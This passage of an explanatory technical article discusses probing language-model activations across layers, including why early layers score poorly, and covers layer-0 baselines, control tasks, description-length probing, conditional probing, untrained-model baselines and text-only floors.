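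Even a simple property unrelated to meaning, such as a token's position, can be hard to read from the earliest layers. In T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a company research post, linear probes predicted a token's position from its activations in seven models. The best layer was never one of the first two. In Llama 3.1 8B it was layer 5, with an $R^2$ of 0.79, and in Gemma 2 9B it was layer 11, with 0.87. GPT-2's layer-0 vectors already include the position, so its low early score can't mean that the model has yet to work it out. The probe does best at layer 6, where it explains only 36% of the variation.

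## Why early layers score poorly

The usual explanation for low scores in early layers is that the model has not yet computed the property being probed. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, probed eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models for jealousy and for circumstances that provoke it, such as a rival doing better. Accuracy fluctuated widely in the early layers and approached 100% in the middle-to-late layers. They interpreted the early fluctuation as a sign that "semantic concepts have not yet formed". *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) describes a similar general view in the field, that early layers hold mostly local, surface-level information and deeper layers integrate it into more abstract representations.

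Experiments that altered models' activations support this explanation, because they showed early layers assembling words and recalling facts. But a low score alone doesn't establish it. The information could also be present in a form that a linear probe can't use or at a token the researcher didn't probe, or the researcher may have fitted the probe badly.

### What the early layers build

Models often receive a word in pieces. A tokenizer may split "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", and at layer 0 none of the three vectors represents the whole word. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, combines such pieces into words. The researchers took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between words, keeping endings like "ing" at the end. At each layer, a probe classified the last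 token's vector as a word or nonword using its four nearest neighbours in the training set. Accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers, rose steeply between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer 13. For words of three or more tokens, accuracy was only 61% when the probe used the second-to-last token. That token's vector can include information from every piece except the last, so the probe seems to detect complete words rather than pieces that often occur together.

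Kaplan and colleagues split words like "eating" into "eat" and "ing", and could recover the whole word from the vector of the last piece 85% of the time. When they deleted the MLP outputs that pointed towards the whole word, in about 5% of layers, the rate fell to 18%. Deleting the same number of random MLP outputs made almost no difference.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out the steps in more detail by splitting words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token. When "poor" is split into "po" and "or", the late layers still produce nearly the same vector as for the whole word. When "error" is split into "err" and "or", the vector is much less similar to the one for the whole word. Both words end in the same piece, so the vector at the last position can differ between them only because of attention. They then used activation patching, which copies an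 activation from one run of the model into another. Copying the second layer's attention output from the "poor" run into the "error" run moved the final vector 53% of the way towards "poor".

They also compared words that share their first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". Copying the attention output achieved only 1%, while copying the same layer's MLP output achieved 53%. Attention therefore brings in a signal about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one. The same two steps occur in all 12 models they tested. Most of this process takes one to five layers in models whose attention uses relative positions, like Llama, and five to ten in models that add a position vector to the embedding, like GPT-2.

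Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLP as retrieving the word from an internal lexicon, but Busigin and Pinter found that the result improved smoothly as they raised the MLP's output from zero to its normal strength, without the jump they would expect from looking up an entry. The studies also differ on timing. By layer 3, the stream carries enough information for the rest of the model to finish most of the reconstruction of a two-piece word. But when Kaplan and colleagues compared the stream with the embeddings of whole words, they found good matches only from about layer 8. The information is therefore present several layers before this comparison can detect it.

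Once the model has assembled a name, it can add information about the thing named. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". They used a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J. At each layer, they applied the model's output step to the vector at the subject's last token, which ranks the whole vocabulary. They counted how many of the top 50 tokens appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2, the top tokens include "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In GPT-2, the share of related tokens rises from about 4% for the average of the subject's embeddings to nearly 50% in the upper layers.

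Some of that rise could come from the readout. The output step is meant for the last layer, and Geva and colleagues acknowledge that it is only approximate elsewhere, especially in early layers. Their interventions avoid this problem by comparing the same layer with and without part of the earlier computation. In GPT-2, switching off the MLPs in a run of ten early layers cut the share of related tokens at layer 40 by about 88%, whereas switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. They found similar trends at other layers and in GPT-J. So the early MLPs do add the associations, and the readout alone does not explain the low early scores.

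The answer reaches the last token of the prompt in later layers. When Geva and colleagues stopped that token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. In a prompt about Beats Music that ends in "by", a probe for facts about the company could therefore succeed at the token "Music" in a much earlier layer than at "by".

Other models may work differently. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the role of early MLPs in GPT-style models but found that Qwen-based models rely more on attention. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) found that composition in several Qwen3 base models happens mainly in the interior layers, while the first layers mostly preserve or reinforce what the residual stream already contains.

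### One negated sentence, layer by layer

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced prompts like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" through Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

At layer 0, the vector for "amphibian" is the same as it would be without "not". If the tokenizer has split the word, the early layers combine the pieces, and their MLPs may add associations such as frogs. Attention then moves information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". In the middle layers, attention passes a representation of the whole phrase "not an amphibian" to the final "a", where it promotes answers like "mammal". The same attention steps also suppress the idea of an amphibian, but less strongly. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) also found that changing activations had the largest effect in the middle of the model, around layers 4 and 5.

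Suppose a researcher trains a probe to distinguish these prompts from copies without "not". If the probe averages over all tokens, it can succeed at layer 0, because only one version contains the vector for "not". If it reads only the token "amphibian", it starts at chance and improves once attention has moved information about the negation to that token. If it reads only the final "a", it also starts at chance and may not do well until the middle layers. The researcher could publish any of these three curves as evidence of the depth at which the model represents negation.

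The last layers can then reverse some of this processing. Llama 3.1 ranks the right answer higher on only 50.5% of the negated prompts, compared with 95.2% of the ordinary ones, and produces errors like "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Yet adding the negation shifted its output towards the right answer in 97.4% of cases. Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to attention heads in the later layers that promote words associated with the negated one. Blocking attention from a well-chosen layer onwards raised accuracy on negated prompts to 67.8%.

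### Present, but not linearly readable

Since processing cannot create information about the input, no layer can hold more information about a text than the embeddings do. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show that it cannot hold less either, as long as no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors. Let $S$ be the sentence, $T$ the label, and $\mathrm{BERT}(S)$ the vectors at all positions together. If every sentence has its own set of vectors, one can in principle run the model backwards, and

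$$I(T;S) \;\ge\; I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \;\ge\; I\big(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\big) \;=\; I(T;S).$$

Both ends of the chain are equal, so every quantity between them must be equal too. The same argument works for any layer. If a probe with access to all positions scores 50% at layer 0 and 95% at layer 12, both layers still contain the same amount of information about the label.

The equality doesn't apply to a single position, which starts with only its own token. Once attention has run, the position's vector may in principle hold everything that came before. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in models that read from left to right, two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same vector at the last token if training starts from random weights. They also ran billions of comparisons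 on six language models and found no two prompts that gave the same vector. However, the smallest distances between prompts in GPT-2 Small grow with depth, so the differences that identify a prompt can be very slight in the early layers.

If the information is always there, a rising curve must measure something else. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a suitable quantity. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of probes that the researcher allows. The usable information in a vector $h$ about a label $y$ is

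$$I_{\mathcal V}(h \to y) \;=\; \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[\varnothing](y)\big] \;-\; \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[h](y)\big].$$

Here $f[h](y)$ is the probability that probe $f$ assigns to the correct label given $h$, and $f[\varnothing](y)$ is the probability it assigns without any input. The first term is the lowest average loss that any allowed probe can reach without the activations, and the second is the lowest it can reach with them. The difference is ordinary mutual information if $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function. A linear layer sweep is meant to estimate the difference when $\mathcal V$ contains only logistic regressions.

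Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through processing. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. An ordinary reader can't use that information until the message is decrypted. Recalling facts is similar. The sentence "The city of Zagreb is in Japan" is enough to tell that the claim is false, but only for a reader who knows some geography. A language model stores that knowledge in its weights, which act as the key.

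The smallest example is exclusive or (XOR). Suppose a vector has two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose also that the next layer adds a third coordinate, $c = \max(0, a+b-1)$, which a single MLP unit can compute.

| $a$ | $b$ | Label | $c$ | $a + b - 2c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
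| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the four cases are equally common, $a$ and $b$ together contain one bit of information about the label, which is enough to determine it. But neither is correlated with the label, so the best logistic regression sets both weights to zero and predicts 50% every time, which means its usable information is zero. Any other choice of weights also gives an AUC of exactly 0.5, although some thresholds classify three of the four cases correctly. With $c$ available, the weighted sum in the last column equals the label, so a linear probe can classify every case correctly. Phrases like "not wonderful" in Leung's experiment have this structure. Negation is $a$, a positive word is $b$, and the phrase is positive overall when exactly one of them is present.

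In the XOR example, the first layer has only the information needed to compute the answer. A network can also have the answer itself in a form that a linear probe misses. BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, published a puzzle about a small network that detects eight properties of a short text, such as whether it mentions food or a country. In one hidden layer with 64 coordinates, linear probes read seven of the properties with an AUC of at least 0.995. For "country", the linear probe scores 0.487, no better than chance, while a small MLP probe scores 0.987.

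The network stores "country" on the same axis as "food". Texts that mention food lie on the positive side and other texts on the negative side, while texts that mention a country lie close to zero. A linear probe can only use how far along an axis a text lies, so it can't separate the country texts in the middle from the other texts at both ends. Squaring the position on the food axis predicts "country" with an AUC of 0.976. The network was built as a puzzle and is much smaller than a language model, but it shows that a linear probe can score at chance on a feature that the network encodes almost perfectly.

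Sometimes a probe scores poorly because of the labels the researcher chose. In a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes did poorly at reading whether a square held a black or a white piece. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, later found that they do well if the labels are "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move. Whether a piece is black depends on whether it is "mine" and on whether black is about to move, which is another XOR.

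Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex, because a better probe gives a tighter estimate of the mutual information between the label $T$ and the vector $R$. For any probe $q$, the mutual information is at least $H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$, where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average loss given the vector. Their advice is right for estimating the total information, but it doesn't help locate a computation, since a perfect probe with access to all positions would produce a flat curve across layers. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that a perfect probe would teach us about language rather than about the model. They recommend studying how easy the information is to extract, which a restricted probe measures.

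Comparing a linear probe with an MLP probe is still useful, but the MLP probe can score higher for two reasons. In the BlueDot network, the MLP probe decodes an answer the network has already computed. On the first layer of the XOR example, an MLP probe would also score perfectly, but the probe itself would be computing the XOR. To tell these cases apart, a researcher can train an equally flexible probe on the layer-0 vectors of the same words. If that probe does just as well, the success of the probe at a later layer is no evidence that the model has computed anything.

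### The information is at another token

A token that is the same in every prompt, like the full stop discussed earlier, gives a probe no information at layer 0. Shou and Guan's probes had this problem because every prompt about a rival's superiority ended with the words "The level of advantage is" and they probed the final token. Their method uses the difference between the average vectors for the two classes as its direction, and at layer 0 this difference is exactly zero. In the next few layers, the score depends on how much information attention has carried from the scenario to "is". The words of the scenario may already hold plenty of relevant information by then. In one of their examples, a singer performs badly and the next one either "sounded like a professional" or forgot the words. An average over the scenario's tokens would include "professional" from layer 0.

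Some of Shou and Guan's probes scored well in very early layers. They suspect these probes relied on superficial cues, such as sentence length, because the probes performed poorly when applied to later layers. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the poor transfer doesn't prove it, because a model can represent the same property along different directions at different depths.

Averaging over all tokens avoids the problem of the fixed last token, but at layer 0 it loses word order. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have the same average because they contain the same words. This holds even in models that add position vectors, because the same position vectors go into both averages. The equality that Pimentel and colleagues proved doesn't apply to this average, because it requires the vectors of all positions, kept separate and in order.

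No single choice is best. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, compared pooling methods at three layers each of two small Gemma models. Averaging beat the last token on one collection of datasets, which included news topics, banking questions and short biographies. On a second collection, the last token usually did better. EleutherAI also tested attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. For a text with vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$, a simple version computes

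$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \,(v \cdot h_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\,(q \cdot h_i + m\,i),$$

where the probe learns $q$, $v$ and the position weight $m$. Versions with eight sets of weights mostly beat averaging on the first collection, but had no clear advantage over the last token on the second. The weights also indicate where the information is. When EleutherAI trained such a probe on the biographies, for example, it gave high weight to words related to gender.

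Even for a property of a single word, the surrounding text affects the curve. Tikhomirova and Wulff studied 58 word properties and obtained each word's vector in three ways: with the word on its own, with the word in the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and as an average over 50 natural sentences containing the word. When a word had several tokens, they averaged the tokens' vectors.

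Tikhomirova and Wulff's main measure was selectivity, the probe's $R^2$ minus the $R^2$ of the same kind of probe trained on shuffled values. Putting the words in context raised the median selectivity by 0.112 and improved the results for every property. It also changed where in the model the properties seemed to be located. Isolated words gave sharper peaks in later layers, while words in context gave flatter curves that stayed at 80% to 90% of the maximum through much of the model. They describe the effect of the extraction method as comparable in size to the differences between models or architectures. So a researcher who probed isolated words in one model and words in context in another could mistake the effect of the method for a difference between the models.

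The extraction method can have little effect at layer 0, where a word's vector doesn't depend on its neighbours. Most of the difference between methods must arise after that, as attention adds context. This suggests that some of the late peaks for isolated words occur because the model was given so little context, not because the property is encoded deep in the model.

Some results hold when the method changes. The final layer is never the most selective for any property in any model, and the order of the properties by depth is fairly stable. With vectors averaged over sentences, word frequency has an earlier centre of mass than emotional tone or concreteness, and the order of all 58 properties correlates above 0.30 between any two models. Within the same type of architecture, the correlation can exceed 0.70. Comparing the depths of two properties under one method is therefore safer than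 giving either an absolute depth.

### The probe fails for statistical reasons

Usable information is defined for the best probe in the allowed set, but a researcher has to find a good one from limited data. In theory, BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. Yet Pimentel and colleagues' estimates were lower for BERT in six of their eleven languages, with the largest gap in Turkish, at 4.2% of the total uncertainty about the label. They attribute these theoretically impossible results to the difficulty of fitting the probes with finite training sets.

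*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines information as how much a probe can learn from a given amount of data. Information in this sense can grow as a model processes its input. Two layers can therefore hold the same content in equally linear form and still differ in how many examples a probe needs to learn it.

The scale of the activations is a common source of trouble. Take a ridge regression with one input $x$, which has mean zero and standard deviation $s$ over $N$ texts. With penalty $\alpha$, the fitted weight is

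$$\hat w = \frac{N s^2}{N s^2 + \alpha}\; w_{\text{unpenalised}}.$$

Suppose $x$ determines the target perfectly, with $N = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 100$. If $s = 1$, the probe keeps 91% of the correct weight and reaches an $R^2$ of 0.99 on the training texts. If the activations are eight times smaller, about the difference between late and early layers that Reblitz-Richardson found in OLMo-2, the probe keeps only 14% of the weight and $R^2$ drops to 0.25, even though $x$ still determines the target perfectly. AUC would not change in this example, because shrinking a single weight doesn't change how the texts are ranked. With many coordinates it can change, because the penalty shrinks some weights more than others.

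Scales vary even more between model families. Shou and Guan steered Llama and Qwen by adding a vector of length 15 to their activations, but needed one of length 3,000 for Gemma. A penalty that suits one family may therefore work very badly for another.

A few coordinates with very large values can cause the same kind of problem within one layer, because they dominate any probe that relies on distances, even if they are unrelated to the label. A similar effect may explain part of the low early accuracy in the word test by Kaplan and colleagues. In the first layers, the nearest neighbours of a vector for "ing" are likely to be other vectors for "ing", and the test's real words and nonwords share the same endings. A nearest-neighbour probe could then score near chance even if some direction separated the two groups. The test is worth repeating with a linear probe. Busigin and Pinter used one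 on a related question, predicting whether the model would successfully reassemble a split word, and reached an AUC of 0.94 by layer 3.

With too little data, by contrast, the probe fits the training texts well but fails on new ones. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in estimated usable information for linear regression with bounded weights. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ examples, so halving it takes four times as many texts. It also grows with roughly the square of the largest activation size. A fixed penalty can therefore constrain the probe too much in early layers, where activations are small, and too little in late ones.

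Overfitting can also distort selectivity, which is meant to correct for it. Tikhomirova and Wulff used 4,000 words at a time and heavy penalties, but their probes on shuffled values still had an $R^2$ as low as −0.58, far worse than guessing the average. Selectivity subtracts this $R^2$, so a negative value raises it and can make a layer where probes overfit badly look better than it is. The choice between selectivity and plain $R^2$ does affect which layers appear best. In their five encoder models, which include BERT, the last fifth of the layers contains 7% of the best layers by selectivity and 30% by plain $R^2$.

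Probe scores also depend on the fitting procedure. EleutherAI's probes on averaged vectors did better with the LBFGS optimiser than with AdamW, although the best possible linear probe doesn't depend on the optimiser. If probes are harder to optimise on some layers than on others, the layer-by-layer curve will reflect this too.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different response to a change in the experiment.

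| Explanation of the low early score | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The model has not computed the property yet | Fit linear and MLP probes at every token, with tuned penalties and ample data. Give an equally flexible probe the layer-0 vectors of all the words. | The linear score stays low at every token. The MLP probe does no better than the one with the layer-0 vectors. |
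| The layer has the property in non-linear form | Run the same comparison. | The MLP probe clearly beats both the linear probe and the flexible probe at layer 0. |
| The information is at another token | Probe each position separately, or use an attention probe. | Another position scores well at the same layer. |
| The researcher fitted the probe badly | Standardise the activations, tune the penalty for each layer, and double the training set. | The early score rises, while the later scores change little. |

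These explanations can also be true at the same time. In the negation prompt, the early vector at the final "a" may lack usable information about "not", while a probe at "amphibian" has the negation but would need to combine it with the noun. It makes sense to check the fitting and the choice of token first, because mistakes in either affect both the linear and the MLP probe.

If the score is still low after all the tests, "not yet built" means different things for different properties. For a probe on a fixed last token, attention has not yet moved a usable signal to that token. For "not wonderful", both words may have reached the same position without the model having combined them. For the statement about Zagreb, the model has not yet brought in the geography stored in its weights. In each case the text already determined the answer, but the model has not yet represented it at that token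 in a form that a simple readout can use.

A rise in the curve between layers 3 and 12 means that the layers in between made the property easier to read at the probed position. The rise doesn't show which components did this, or whether they built the property or copied it from another position where it was already readable. Geva and colleagues could attribute the recall of facts to early MLPs because they switched those MLPs off. Shou and Guan also intervened, steering the model at every layer, and found that the effects were erratic in the early layers and reliable in later ones. That fits their view that the concept forms in the middle of the model. But they steered by adding a direction estimated from the same final token, and in the early layers that token may not yet have received the information.

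## Telling meaning from wording when an early layer scores well

A high score in an early layer can mislead as much as a low one. Leung's probe for phrases like "not wonderful" started at chance in Gemma 3 1B. But in the simpler half of the same experiment, the probe only had to tell positive adjectives from negative ones in fixed sentence templates. It classified all 48 test sentences correctly at layer 0, before any attention or MLP had run, and stayed at 100% through nearly all of the model's 26 layers.

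For the phrases with and without "not", accuracy was 0.50 at layer 0 and stayed between 0.56 and 0.64 over the next three layers. It then climbed from 0.73 at layer 4 to 0.97 at layer 6, and reached 1.00 at layer 8. With 64 test prompts, the standard error at chance is about 0.06, so the first clear rise is at layer 4. Both probes reach 1.00, so reporting only the best score would make the two results look the same.

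The perfect score at layer 0 points to a problem with the dataset. Leung averaged the vectors of all tokens, and a linear probe on an average is itself an average:

$$w \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i\Big) + b \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w \cdot e_i) + b.$$

At layer 0, the vector $e_i$ depends only on the token, so each word contributes the same score regardless of the words around it. If adding up these scores classifies every test sentence correctly, the test doesn't require combining words. A perfect score at layer 20 on the same sentences is then no evidence that the model combines words.

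Leung had tried to prevent this by keeping every test adjective out of the training set, but it didn't help because "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar embeddings. The layer-0 score therefore reflects something the model has learned about the meaning of single words only.

### The layer-0 baseline

The easiest check is to subtract the layer-0 score from each later layer's score. By layer 8, the gain is 50 points for the negated phrases and zero for the adjectives.

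The baseline should use the vectors of all the words, even if the sweep itself reads only the last token. If the last token were a full stop, even the adjective sentences would start at 50%, and the curve would look as if the model were building the concept. A probe on the average of the layer-0 vectors would still score 100%.

If a probe beats this baseline, single words alone can't explain its score, but short word patterns still could. A classifier that counts word pairs could learn that "not wonderful" is negative without learning how negation works, if the pair appears in its training data.

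### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this a probe can do. They probed ELMo, the recurrent model mentioned earlier, for 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed, so that "ran" might count as an adjective everywhere. Nothing about language predicts such tags, so a probe can only learn them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are their results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent:

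| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes do almost equally well on the real task, but the large MLP can learn random tags nearly as well as the real ones. Shrinking it to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes at the time, did not reliably help.

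The linear probe is slightly less accurate on real tags with ELMo's second layer than with its first, at 96.6%, but its selectivity is higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from word identity, which is easier to read there and helps a probe guess the tag. This is a general risk with early layers, where word identity is most accessible and memorising is easiest.

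The second layer's selectivity is higher only because the probe does worse on the random tags, so it doesn't show that the layer represents parts of speech better. If word identity fades with depth, as Li and Subramani found for lemmas in newer models, selectivity can rise from layer to layer while the property stays equally readable.

Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks don't resemble language. A real tagger has to decide whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity contradicted the study's other evidence. The paper's probe, which uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, reached 74% on random tags and so looked like the least selective of those compared, although another test had suggested the opposite.

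Many studies, including Leung's, use the simpler shuffled-label baseline, which should stay near chance because nothing a probe memorises from shuffled labels helps it on the test set. Leung reports a peak selectivity of 0.73 for the adjectives at layer 3, where accuracy on the real labels was 1.00. The control probe must therefore have scored 0.27, far below chance. With two equally common classes, any selectivity above 0.50 means that the control scored below chance by luck.

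Selectivity was high even though the test could be solved from the embeddings alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This is true in a narrow sense, because the embeddings encode the adjectives' sentiment. But neither kind of control can detect that single words in a dataset are enough to determine the answer.

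A control works best when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

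### Description length

Accuracy doesn't reflect how difficult it is for a probe to extract the labels from the activations. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difficulty in bits. If two people have the activations but only one has the labels, the measure is the number of bits that person must send for the other to recover every label.

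In the online version of the code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block of $n_1$ labels costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ classes, because nobody has a trained probe yet. Both people then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block:

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S}\; \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{block } j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_i \mid x_i)}.$$

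Here $S$ is the number of blocks, $x_i$ is the activation vector for text $i$, and $q_{j-1}$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before block $j$. The more probability $q_{j-1}$ assigns to the correct labels in block $j$, the fewer bits it takes to encode them.

In a made-up yes-or-no task, the labels for 800 texts are sent in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. The first block takes 100 bits at either layer. At layer A, the probe gives the correct labels a probability of 0.9 from the second block on, so the remaining 700 labels take 0.152 bits each and the total is 206 bits. At layer B, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for the three remaining blocks, and the total is 364 bits. The final probes are equally good, but the one at layer B needed more examples to reach that level.

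Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment on ELMo. Accuracy is in per cent and code length in thousands of bits:

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, because the word alone determines its random tag, while its real tag can depend on the sentence. Code length ranks the two tasks correctly, giving the real tags a shorter code, because the probe has to learn the random tags one word at a time. Accuracy ranked the tasks wrongly in eight of the ten probe settings that Voita and Titov tried at layer 0, and code length did so in none.

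Code length also separates layers more reliably than accuracy does. In one run, accuracy was 97.48% at layer 1 and 97.31% at layer 2, but with another random seed layer 2 scored higher, 97.48% to 97.38%. The code lengths for the two layers stayed well apart across seeds.

A short code means that the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, and a lexical cue is one such pattern. Leung's adjectives would presumably have a very short code at layer 0.

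### Conditional probing

Subtracting the layer-0 score penalises a later layer for any layer-0 information it has lost. Kunz and Kuhlmann gave their probe two layers at once because of this problem. Suppose the layer-0 vectors are enough to tag 90% of words correctly, and a later layer holds only what they lack, the unusual tags of the other 10%. A probe on that later layer alone might score 40%, 50 points below the baseline.

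Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, use the same remedy, but always pair a layer with layer 0 instead of the layer just below it. If $B$ is the baseline vector and $h$ the layer's vector, the conditional score is

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}]),$$

where the zeros only fill the space that $h$ would take. In the example, the probe with both vectors could reach 100%, so the conditional score would be 10 points.

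In ELMo, subtracting layer 0's score shows that layer 1 adds 0.20 bits of usable information about coarse part-of-speech tags and layer 2 adds 0.16. Conditioning on layer 0 instead gives 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the gap between the two layers disappears. RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, shows a similar effect. Part-of-speech information seems to decay in its later layers, but only the portion already available at layer 0 decays. For sentiment and named entities, conditioning on layer 0 did not change the trend.

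The result depends on what the baseline includes. Hewitt and colleagues probed individual words for their tags and used the same word's embedding as the baseline, $B$. After one layer of attention, a word's vector can also include the identity of the previous word, and this counts as a gain over $B$ even though it is still only wording. For a probe on the last token, a baseline of that token's embedding alone would remove almost none of the information about wording, so it makes more sense to condition on the layer-0 vectors of the whole text.

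### Untrained models

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a probe's success on it must come from the input, the architecture and the probe. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found this baseline to be surprisingly high in recurrent networks. They also varied the amount of data for training the probe, a small MLP. The figures are accuracies in per cent for part-of-speech tags, and the last column is a rule that gives each word its most common tag:

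| Training data for the probe | Untrained network, layer 1 | Best trained network | Most common tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.8 | 97.0 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 90.6 | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |

With all the training data, the untrained network is only about three points behind. With 1%, the gap is 20 points and the simple rule does better than the untrained network. Zhang and Bowman suggest that random weights still mix neighbouring words into each vector, and a probe with enough examples can memorise which combinations go with which tags. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify a neighbouring word from a vector. The untrained networks did better on this task than every trained one.

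In the untrained networks, the first layer also scored higher than the second, 93.8% to 90.3%. A drop from one layer to the next in a trained model may therefore come partly from the architecture, which is a reason to probe every layer of an untrained copy rather than just one.

Random mixing contributes more on some tasks than on others. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embeddings but randomised the weights above them. For grammatical relations between words, accuracy is 80.9% at layer 0, 90.3% at the first random layer and 94.0% at the first trained layer, so random weights account for almost three quarters of the improvement. For semantic roles, the figures are 81.1%, 84.4% and 91.9%, so random weights account for less than a third.

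The baseline also depends on whether the copy keeps the trained embeddings. If they are random too, the vectors for "glorious" and "wonderful" are unrelated, and a probe for Leung's adjectives should score near chance. The trained model would easily beat this baseline because of its embeddings, even if its layers contributed nothing.

### Text-only floors

A more direct way to find out what the wording gives away is to train a classifier on the text without using the language model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, builds a general scale for probe scores on this idea. The floor is the score that a chosen set of simple inputs can reach, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. If $T$ is the property, $O$ the simple inputs and $I$ the full input, then for a numerical property

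$$\text{floor} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

These are the highest $R^2$ values that any predictor could reach from $O$ and from $I$. The normalised score is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

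Garg calls the gap the headroom. It can vanish because the simple inputs already predict the property, which raises the floor, or because even the full input doesn't reveal it, which lowers the ceiling.

Garg tested the scale on small transformers that combine the results of several studies into one estimate, a task where both reference points can be calculated exactly. On a noisier kind of data, the probe's $R^2$ for a hidden quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The normalised score went from 0.78 to 0.82, so the noisier data were less informative, but the model used them about as well. Conditional probing alone would not have shown this, because the gain over the same simple inputs roughly halved.

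For language models, the exact ceiling is usually unknown, and Garg sets it to 1. The floor comes from classifiers trained on word and character sequences, using the same training data as the probe. Two cases show how much the floor matters:

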